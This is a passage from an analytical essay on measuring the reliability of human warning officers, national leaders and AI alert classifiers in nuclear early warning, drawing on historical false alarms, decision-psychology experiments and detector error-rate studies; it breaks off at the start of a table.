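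On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warnings returned and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time, SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the false data correctly. Congress's auditors at GAO were more alarmed. They wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO officials testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two views are compatible, since starting bomber engines falls far short of launching an attack but could still frighten an adversary who noticed it.

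The two senators also found "an air of confusion" after the staff had recognised the data as false, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown had a similar worry and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a command centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon reported four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a likely cause of the false alarm. The Soviet satellite on watch, an American missile base in Montana and the sun had lined up, and high clouds near the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor.

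Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has since reconstructed the night in more detail in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He reports that Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensor, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov then reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. Because the picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, it could be used to check the computer's interpretation but not the sensor.

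Petrov later gave other reasons for his doubts. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) recounts that he had learned in training to expect an all-out American attack, so five missiles seemed far too few. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier and was known for false alarms. He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, despite the tensions that autumn.

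These were sensible reasons, but they would also have applied to some real attacks. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, an officer who reasoned as Petrov did might have dismissed them. Distrust of the satellites would also have made Petrov slower to believe a correct warning. His decision is evidence that an officer can resist a false alarm, but we can infer little from it about whether he would have recognised an attack. He also said that he froze for a time, unable to pick up the phone, and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan".

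Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own account. Podvig relies heavily on journalist David Hoffman's 2006 interview with Petrov, more than 22 years after the alarm, and says documents on Soviet incidents are "virtually nonexistent". There is other evidence that the alarm happened and that a high-level commission investigated it, although one semi-official Russian history seems to place the alarm in July. Accounts differ even on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", while Podvig and Chatham House, a London think tank, say he reported the alarm as false. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's word, but the details deserve less confidence than those of the American incidents, which officials wrote down within days or months.

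The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes that his superiors would have launched if he had confirmed the alarm. They had several ways to find out that it was false. The computer appears to have sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above Petrov's. Ground radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, and they showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

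Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating. Its leaders would have responded to a warning alone with at most a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not order a launch.

Podvig's confidence in this has varied. In 2000 he and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous". In a 2022 post on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he was certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, and in 2025 he thought it likely. His later view rests on a close study of Soviet procedures and is probably nearer the truth. But it describes how the system was meant to work, and Podvig writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. For an assessor, the case counts as one correct report by one officer in a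 chain with several other checks.

### A real rocket, January 1995

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 involved no missile, but on 25 January 1995 a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from that site, and by all indications the early-warning system raised an alarm.

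Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. A more accurate classifier would not have prevented this alarm, because the radar had correctly detected a rocket in flight. The specification for the alert classifier includes a list of announced launches, but the list would help only if somebody kept it up to date.

The next day, President Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a terminal for conferring with the military leadership, during the incident. Podvig doubts this, because no knowledgeable source without an interest in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the device to Yeltsin a day later. Podvig does not establish how long the operators took to dismiss the alarm or what convinced them, so the 1995 incident is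 the weakest of the four cases as evidence about human judgment.

### Why four correct answers are not a success rate

People got the right answer in all four cases, but four cases are too few to show that people are reliable. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all four right one time in 16.

The cases are also a biased sample because they exclude the worst possible failures. If leaders had believed a false alarm and launched, there might be no historians to record it. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that General George Butler, who took over SAC in 1991, credited the world's survival of the Cold War to "skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected it was mostly the last. That is a commander's impression, not a measurement, but the history of survived alarms cannot refute it.

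People would survive lesser mistakes, but these often stay secret or go unrecorded. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false warnings caused by computer and communications faults. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such warnings might happen two or three times a year. The public did not learn of a six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012.

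Even well-known details can be wrong. In a famous story, an aide telephoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning in November 1979 to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. But a night-time call about 2,200 missiles would fit June 1980 at least as well, because the faulty chip was then inserting twos among zeros.

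Hart and Goldwater provide a larger sample. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They never called a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president. But even if each evaluation had carried an independent 2 percent chance of a mistaken call to the president, there would still have been about a one-in-20 chance of getting through all 147 without one. At that pace, a 2 percent error rate would mean about two mistaken calls a year. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, which further limits how high the error rate could plausibly be, but it is hard to say by how much without counts of evaluations for other years.

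Podvig writes that in the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One centre obeyed, and the others recognised the order as an error and ignored it. The incident came close to being an experiment, but the centres may have telephoned each other, so their judgments were not necessarily independent. The result is also not entirely reassuring, because a force that ignores a convincing false order might ignore a real one.

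This evidence provides no information about the missed-attack rate, because none of these attacks was real. The November 1979 false alarm came closest to a surprise test of whether people would believe an attack was happening, but the test data did not reach the separate sensor displays, so staff could discover that it was false. In a real attack, those displays would also have shown missiles, and nobody knows how quickly staff would have accepted that the attack was real.

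### Ordinary failures

The people in these stories were mostly alert and well trained, but a measurement of human reliability should also count more routine lapses. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East wanted to demonstrate the system to a visiting party official and ran its computer in training mode without telling headquarters. According to Podvig, the simulated Chinese attack set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

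On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. A supervisor had begun an unannounced drill at a change of shift, using a recording that contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "this is not a drill". Others in the room understood that it was a drill, but the officer at the alert terminal later told investigators that they had believed the attack was real. The officer chose the live alert and confirmed it when prompted.

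The military confirmed within about three minutes that there was no missile, but the agency, which had no correction message ready, took 38 minutes to send one to people's phones. As in June 1980, people found the error much faster than they undid the alarm. The agency was a civil one with no role in nuclear command, but its software required human approval, and the person who gave it had misunderstood the situation.

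Removals under the US military's Personnel Reliability Program also provide some evidence on fitness for duty. The military screens people who work with nuclear weapons and removes those it considers unsuitable, for example because of drug use, drinking, mental illness or misconduct. Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, pointed out that it removed roughly 3 to 5 percent of these people each year from the mid-1970s to about 1990, more than 60,000 removals in all.

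These figures cover everyone from guards to submarine crews and count only removals for problems that somebody caught, so they do not give an error rate for warning teams. A fall in removals could mean healthier staff or laxer screening. The figures do show that real staff can fall well short of an ideal officer.

In January 2014, the US Air Force suspended 92 of the roughly 190 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana for cheating on proficiency tests or for knowing about the cheating and not reporting it. Their job is to launch missiles, not assess warnings, and cheating on a written test does not show that someone would fail in a crisis. But the tests were supposed to measure competence, so an assessor who relied on the scores would have overrated these officers.

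### What the people who got it right had in common

In every case where we know how people recognised a false alarm, they could compare it with information that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. In 1979 and 1980, officers had direct data from the satellites and some of the radars. Petrov could look at the picture that the computer had misread. In Hawaii, officials could call the military. The Russian radar operators in 1995 apparently lacked such a check, because Norway's notice had not reached them.

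People also used judgment when procedure pointed towards escalation. On 3 October 1979, a radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. It had in fact picked up a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started an emergency call that included Brzezinski and Brown. The staff considered it but brought Odom into a lower-level call instead. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

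Many of them also had reasons to doubt any alarm. They knew that the equipment failed, expected a real attack to look different, and thought an attack unlikely at that moment. Such doubts help people reject false alarms, but also make them more likely to reject real ones, and may disappear in a crisis. In work summarised by the National Security Archive, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more strongly in 1979 and 1980 if relations with Moscow had been tenser or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false warnings.

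Separate evidence can show that an alarm is true as well as that it is false. After June 1980, SAC therefore required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the bomber crews. Previously, SAC had told the officer to alert them at any sign of an attack. If a single AI processed everything on the screens, the officer could no longer make that comparison, and the good record of 1979 and 1980 would be a poor guide to how well people would handle warnings.

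## Measuring the leaders who decide

It soon becomes clear whether a warning officer was right. A leader's decision about using nuclear weapons is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about which outcomes are worth which risks. Researchers therefore cannot calculate an error rate for leaders as they could for a warning team. They can, however, test whether people's choices change with things that should not matter, such as the wording of a question or the order of the options. Most of these tests have used ordinary volunteers.

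### Who can give the order

The American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch began as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman told the military not to drop any more atomic bombs without his express permission. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. The later argument for sole authority was that long-range missiles left too little time for consultation.

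Beyond Nuclear International's *Madmen and the bomb* (2026) quotes the campaign Back from the Brink, which objects that no one can countermand "a legal launch order". That wording leaves one possible check, since officers must refuse a plainly illegal order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would not have carried out an order he considered illegal, but that he did not know exactly what would have happened next. This check is weak in practice because military lawyers vet the standard options in advance and an officer would have only minutes to object.

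Other nuclear states divide the authority differently:

- **Britain:** The prime minister alone can authorise a launch. Each new prime minister also writes letters to the submarine commanders, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. That decision, at least, happens in a quiet office.
- **India:** Under a policy published in 2003, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use.
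- **Pakistan:** The prime minister chairs a National Command Authority in which the heads of the armed forces sit beside senior ministers.
- **Russia:** The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase. Outsiders do not know for certain whether the president could send an order without the other two.

A formal council may still do what its chair wants. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many leaders of newer nuclear powers run personal regimes, in which institutions and public opinion constrain them less, so their own psychology matters more.

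The need for speed is an argument for sole authority only in a launch under attack. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that sole authority has little benefit when time is not critical.

### Psychic numbing

Psychic numbing is the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of people suffering. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, a 2020 book chapter by Paul Slovic and Lin, describes it as a curve. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin is the Stanford researcher whose principles for AI appeared earlier. If every life counted equally, the value people place on saving lives would rise in a straight line with the number of lives. In experiments, this value rises steeply for the first life and then flattens, so a threat to 88 people feels much like a threat to 87. Sometimes it falls as the number grows.

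The best-known test involving nuclear weapons is a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. They asked Americans to imagine a ground war against Iran that the United States would win, but only after another 20,000 American troops died. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner and save those troops. Some respondents read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million. Sagan and Valentino designed the scenario to resemble Truman's choice in 1945.

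Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that about 56 percent favoured the strike that would kill 100,000 people, and about 48 percent favoured the one that would kill 2 million. Around 59 percent would have supported a president who ordered the strike, whichever death toll they had read about.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in autumn 2024 with 2,957 American adults, roughly half of them Republicans and half Democrats. They varied the stated number of American troops who would die without a strike, from no figure to 40,000. Each respondent first chose between the ground war and one of the two strikes. Later, everyone chose again with both strikes available.

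| | Respondents who first saw the 100,000-death strike | Respondents who first saw the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the strike at first | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Second choice: 100,000-death strike | 28.2% | About 35% |
| Second choice: 2-million-death strike | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Second choice: either strike | 32.2% | About 40% |

The small difference in the first row fits psychic numbing, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that many people reject or accept nuclear use on principle and give little thought to the death toll. But few people wanted the larger strike once they could compare the two, which suggests that they did care about the difference but could not feel it from a single number.

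Slovic and Lin returned to these results in an October 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they write that the 2-million-death option made the other strike look better by comparison, and that support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40 percent. That is true only of the people in the right-hand column. Among those who started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one left total support almost unchanged, at 32.2 percent. Some of the rise in the right-hand column also needs no psychological explanation, since a person can sensibly refuse to kill 2 million people but agree to kill 100,000.

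A comparison between the two columns is more convincing. By the second question, everyone had the same three options and the same facts, and the strike they had seen first was chosen at random. What they had read a few minutes earlier should not have affected their support for a strike, but the two groups differed by about eight points.

Slovic and Lin conclude that making an AI's information more accurate will not by itself give human suffering its proper weight in a decision. Their evidence supports this, because the respondents had exact casualty figures. The same applies to a brief from a human staff officer. An assessor would have to test both whether the facts in the language model's list of options are right and how the list changes the advisers' choices, and then run the same tests on the officer's list.

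### The prominence effect

When two values conflict, people often avoid weighing them against each other and choose the option that does best on the value that is easier to defend. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic demonstrated it in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) with two imaginary road-safety programmes. One would reduce yearly casualties to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of participants chose the expensive programme.

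Other participants saw the same table with one cost missing and had to fill in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers showed which programme they would have preferred at the original prices. Only about 4 percent favoured the more expensive one, which would have meant 70 fewer casualties for another $43 million. People asked to choose between the programmes favoured the one with fewer casualties, because saving lives is easier to defend than saving money.

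Slovic and Lin argue in their 2020 chapter that national security plays this role in decisions about war. A leader focused on protecting the country may give little or no thought to foreign civilians, without deciding that those civilians do not matter. Their evidence for this step is historical. For example, President Obama acknowledged the humanitarian case for intervening in Syria but said his "bottom line" was America's security.

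Saving lives was the dominant value in the road-safety experiment, but the experiment cannot show which value would dominate in a nuclear crisis. The 2026 survey offers more direct evidence. About one in seven respondents supported a strike when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths, and more than one in five did when it mentioned 100 American deaths, even though the strike would kill at least a thousand times as many Iranians. This could be the prominence effect, or some people may value their own country's troops that much more. The latter would be a moral disagreement, which better decision procedures would not remove.

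### Gambling to avoid a loss

People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but to prefer a gamble to a sure loss. In 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the sure option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78 percent took the gamble. The two pairs of options are identical, because saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die.

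A leader who is losing a war may see defeat as a sure loss and take a nuclear gamble to escape it. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) includes this among the ways a nuclear war might start. Leaders might believe that a limited strike could save them from a devastating defeat and also deter the enemy from responding. Onderco and Zutt also draw on this kind of research when they object that not every leader will do whatever it takes to avoid a nuclear crisis.

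Surveys about nuclear weapons support this idea less than they may seem to. In the 2026 study, support for the 100,000-death strike rose from 13.8 percent when no American deaths were mentioned to 50 percent when the ground war would cost 40,000 American lives. But the scenario stated the results of both the strike and the ground war, so neither choice was a gamble. A person who calmly weighed lives would also become more willing to strike as the number of lives saved grew.

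A cleaner comparison in the same study held the number of troops saved at 8,000. Respondents were less willing to save them with a nuclear strike when it cut expected deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it cut deaths from 8,000 to zero. Slovic and colleagues had predicted this from Kahneman and Tversky's theory, in which each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Respondents may also have thought that a strike achieved little if 12,000 Americans still died.

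The theory also makes no firm prediction about a real leader, because the prediction depends on what the leader regards as normal. If the leader compares outcomes with the present, a nuclear exchange is the greatest possible loss. The disease experiment is good evidence that people gamble inconsistently, but it does not show that leaders in a crisis will lean towards nuclear use.

### Eight minutes as president

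Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute tried to add the sirens and deadline that surveys lack by using a virtual-reality simulation. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's codes. The participant plays the president, learns that nuclear missiles seem to be on their way, and has to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles destroy the American ICBMs.

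In "15 minutes to save the world", Borger (2021) describes people shouting at him through his earpiece and from screens while he tried to read three sheets of paper, each with a different option. The most moderate option would have killed at least five million people, and the largest up to 45 million.

According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Kütt told Borger that most participants escalated and very few declined to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a 2026 interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds launched, many despite warnings that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. The Financial Times had earlier reported 90 percent. The two figures may describe different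 groups of participants, but by either figure a large majority launched.

A launch rate can show how often participants err only if researchers mix true and false alarms and compare the responses. Participants may also have felt they were expected to launch missiles because the simulation was about launching them. Outsiders can look for signs of this in transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, which Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited for release in December 2025.

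The three sheets of paper may explain part of the result. In a later survey experiment, Weiner showed some people only a set of nuclear strikes and others the same set plus an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option. Scientific American quotes Weiner's explanation that some people who picked the strike with the fewest deaths really wanted no strike, but lacked the "presence of mind" to ask for an option nobody had offered.

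This finding is more useful than the launch rate because it compares two groups and suggests an easy remedy. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. Weiner's result suggests that the decision could change if the language model left waiting off its list, even though every adviser in the room knows that waiting is possible.

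### Whether volunteers resemble leaders

None of these participants was a head of government. Weiner and Slovic reply that presidents have the same kind of brain as everyone else. Daniel Post, one of Slovic's co-authors and a former adviser to Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, also thinks the findings apply to real decisions.

Slovic and Lin cite an example from Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst. When the Air Force replaced its atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs, the expected death toll of the American war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to Ellsberg, nobody had decided that the extra deaths were necessary. Planners had assigned the new weapons to much the same list of targets. The planners were experts and had years to think, so neither expertise nor time guarantees that someone will weigh the deaths.

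There are also good reasons to expect leaders to behave differently from survey respondents. A respondent faces no consequences for choosing a nuclear strike, whereas a president would. Leaders also hear objections from advisers and calls from allies. The volunteers' answers also vary from one survey to another. In Sagan and Valentino's survey, 56 percent supported the smaller strike when 20,000 troops were at risk, but in the 2024 survey support rose steadily with expected losses and reached only 50 percent at 40,000. If the same scenario gives different percentages in different groups of Americans, we cannot use it to infer the percentage among presidents, let alone among the leaders of North Korea or Pakistan.

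Experience with realistic war games might also help. In June 1983, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part in Proud Prophet, a war game that used actual war plans and ended in a global nuclear exchange. The Reagan administration's language about nuclear war became much less aggressive afterwards. Slovic and Lin report this as a sign that realistic practice can change minds, though other things also changed in American-Soviet relations in those years.

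Such practice seems to be rare. Slovic and Lin know of no president who had adequate briefing or training for this decision. A leader also cannot learn it on the job, as a surgeon does over hundreds of operations, because no living leader has ordered a nuclear strike and seen the results.

On balance, the experiments are good evidence that people's choices about nuclear weapons depend on irrelevant details, and there is no strong reason to think leaders are immune. But how often a leader would order a strike is hard to estimate from these experiments.

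### Illness, drink and stress

A leader may also be impaired during a crisis. On 11 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the British prime minister's office asked for a telephone call with President Nixon. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, told his deputy to put the British off. "When I talked to the President he was loaded," he explained. Kissinger's office transcribed his call with the deputy at the time, so this account does not depend on anyone's memory. The transcript became public in 2004.

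Two weeks later, the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to the region. Late on 24 October, Kissinger and other senior officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. Nixon was upstairs, apparently asleep, and his chief of staff had decided not to wake him.

Both sides of the argument about leaders can cite this episode. The people around an impaired president protected the country from his condition, as institutions are supposed to do. But they improvised, and unelected officials made a decision with nuclear consequences. They could keep a call from reaching Nixon, but they had no legal power to stop an order from him. The code that a president reads out to prove his identity does not show whether he is sober.

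James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, later recalled telling commanders during the president's last days in office to check any unusual order with him first. If he did, he was adding a safeguard that the system lacked, and he probably didn't have the authority to do so.

In 2006, Jonathan Davidson and two other psychiatrists reviewed biographies of the 37 presidents up to Nixon and judged that ten had shown signs of a psychiatric disorder while in office, most often depression. Diagnosis from biographies is unreliable, and many people with depression make sound decisions. The figure is still a useful comparison with the removals under the Personnel Reliability Program, which has never covered the president.

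Claims about living leaders need even more caution. During the war in Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump had many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise nuclear use. The two scholars, who oppose sole authority, judged him from a distance and did not measure any of these characteristics.

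Stress can be assumed without a diagnosis, since any leader facing an apparent attack would feel it. Slovic and Lin consider time pressure the biggest distortion. They suggest requiring a second person, such as the defense secretary, to agree to a launch, but acknowledge that this would be harder while the country keeps the option of launching its ICBMs on warning.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

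No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and this is the best evidence in leaders' favour. Fear of retaliation does not easily explain all of this restraint. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. Deterrence may have played some part, because those opponents had nuclear-armed backers. But both governments faced the kind of loss that is supposed to tempt leaders to gamble, and neither did. These decisions deserve more weight than an online survey as evidence about real leaders.

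Survivorship bias also distorts this record less than it distorts the history of false alarms, because many people would have survived to record the use of a single nuclear bomb on a battlefield in Korea or Vietnam.

Leaders and advisers have at times restrained each other. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy refused, and asked his brother Robert to argue against whatever the group seemed to be agreeing on. Requiring military consent for nuclear use would protect against a reckless president, but letting the military decide would have been worse in this case.

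Luck also played a part in that crisis. American ships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its officers did not know that the charges were only signals. Nautilus' *Why Hasn’t the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet* recounts that two of the three senior officers wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and that the third, Vasili Arkhipov, may have prevented it. Accounts of what happened on board differ, but if this one is right, the outcome depended on which submarine Arkhipov was on.

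The table shows how much we can infer from 81 years, under the unrealistic assumptions that the chance of nuclear use is the same every year and that the years are independent.

| Chance of nuclear use per year | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3% | 8% | 78% |
| 5% | 2% | 92% |

The historical record makes an annual risk of 5 percent hard to believe. It is barely enough to distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent, although these imply very different risks over 50 years. Other estimates are mostly guesses. Bunn cites Kennedy's estimate of a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in 1962, and a 2022 American intelligence estimate of a 50 percent chance that President Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukrainian troops never got close enough to Crimea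 to test the 2022 estimate.

Even on a generous reading, the record covers only decisions to start using nuclear weapons, usually with days to think and a known enemy. It includes no case of an American president deciding how to respond to a false warning of a massive attack, because, as Chambers and colleagues report, staff caught every such warning before a president had to decide. An alert classifier that let more false alarms through would therefore give presidents a kind of decision none of them has faced.

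## Measuring machines that detect attacks

The number of false alarms an alert classifier would pass on depends partly on how good it is and partly on a setting that people choose.

To build a classifier, developers collect recordings of past alerts and label each one as a launch or as something harmless. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished classifier uses these weights to turn the readings from a new alert into a score between 0 and 1.

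A toy version shows the arithmetic. Suppose it has three inputs, each between 0 and 1: how steadily the heat source moves (m), how long it lasts (d) and how close the satellite's view is to the angle at which sunlight glares (g). Suppose also that training produced these weights:

z = 4m + 3d − 3g − 3, and score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

| Alert | m | d | g | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in clear view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
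| Sunlight on a cloud | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| Launch seen near the glare angle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The classifier raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, it reports the first launch and misses the second. A threshold of 0.70 would catch both, but would also raise an alarm for any harmless alert that scored between 0.70 and 0.80. Real networks work in a similar way, with millions of weights and with features that nobody chose by hand.

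The next table shows the same trade-off for an imaginary test on 1,000 harmless alerts and 200 test launches.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed launches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 (4%) | 2 (1%) |
| 0.80 | 10 (1%) | 8 (4%) |
| 0.95 | 2 (0.2%) | 30 (15%) |

No threshold eliminates both misses and false positives, because some launches score lower than some harmless alerts. *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring* (2024) reports that a lower threshold reduced misses but increased false positives. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) compared seven detectors that look for drones in thermal images. One missed 42 percent of the drones, and 37 percent of its detections were false. A larger version missed 54 percent, but only 3 percent of its detections were false, so comparing misses alone would make the smaller version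 look better.

### The case for AI in early warning

Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed attacks but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both because its scores for launches and harmless alerts overlap less. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes one of the optimists' arguments, that AI might reduce both errors in early warning because it can process so much data so quickly.

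Fatigue at the end of a night shift also does not affect a classifier. Shanahan reports that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command accept that it could make detecting and tracking an adversary's forces more consistent.

AI could also combine more data than a team can read in three minutes. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies in September 2026 for software that would merge satellite imagery, radar data and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. The unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

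*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes more specific uses. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other software could compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or spot readings that point to a faulty sensor. If software could dismiss most harmless alerts in seconds, the warning team could spend its three minutes on the few that remained.

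Classifiers are also easier to test than people. Developers can replay thousands of recorded alerts, change one condition at a time and repeat the whole test after every update. An officer taking the same tests would get tired and would remember alerts from earlier rounds.

This is a reasonable case, but most of it concerns what software might do. The Defense Innovation Unit asks companies to show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems, which is the right comparison, but Peck mentions no error rates the software must achieve. A fair test of the alert classifier would set its threshold so that the team using it raised as many false alarms as today's teams do, and then compare how many launches each missed. Merging satellite and radar data would also risk a common-cause failure.

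### Attacks that nobody has recorded

Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent nuclear attack. They are referring to software that predicts an attack from an enemy's preparations, which is harder than recognising a rocket after takeoff. The alert classifier could learn from test launches, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars. But it would have no examples of hundreds of ICBMs leaving their silos at once, or of a missile that an enemy had never flown.

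Developers can simulate the second problem by leaving all recordings of one missile type out of the training data and then testing the classifier on that type. A failure would suggest that the classifier had learned the details of particular missiles instead of what missiles have in common. A pass would be less informative, because a new missile might differ more from the training data than the type they left out.

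It is also hard to guess which unfamiliar cases will cause trouble. In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, Imran (2026) used synthetic signals to train a network to find radio signals from alien technology, another task for which nobody has a real example. Imran set the threshold so that about 1 percent of signal-free recordings would cross it, and the network then found 55 percent of the familiar kind of signal.

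Imran next added signals of other shapes to real telescope recordings, after predicting which shapes the network would detect most easily. The prediction was largely wrong. The network found 90 percent of the brightest S-shaped signals, which Imran had expected to be moderately difficult, but only about 2 percent of the brightest signals of the two shapes predicted to be easier. It found almost none of the pulsed signals at any brightness. Even with the familiar kind of signal, detection fell from 59 percent to 9 percent when the signal became eight times brighter. Imran could not explain this drop, which may be a side effect of how the experiment added the signals. A tester who assumed that brighter signals are always easier to detect would have missed it.

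### Simulated data

Simulation can supply the missing examples, but good results on simulated data can mislead. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 detectors that search infrared images for small targets. Of its three datasets, one is synthetic and two are real, according to *Understand Before Detect* (2026).

After training on synthetic images, the 14 detectors missed between 0.5 and 4 percent of the targets in new synthetic images and between 6 and 14 percent in one of the real datasets. Each detector's miss rate on those real images was at least three times its rate on synthetic ones, so a developer who tested only in simulation would have greatly underestimated how many real targets it would miss.

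Testing on real recordings exposes this gap, but no recordings exist of a massive nuclear attack, the case where developers would depend most on simulation. Shanahan adds that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

### When conditions change

Real data can also differ from the data a classifier will process in use. The table shows how error rates changed in several recent tests. Pang and colleagues, whose results appear in two rows, trained the same detector design once on synthetic images and once on real ones.

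| Task | What changed | Error | Before | After |
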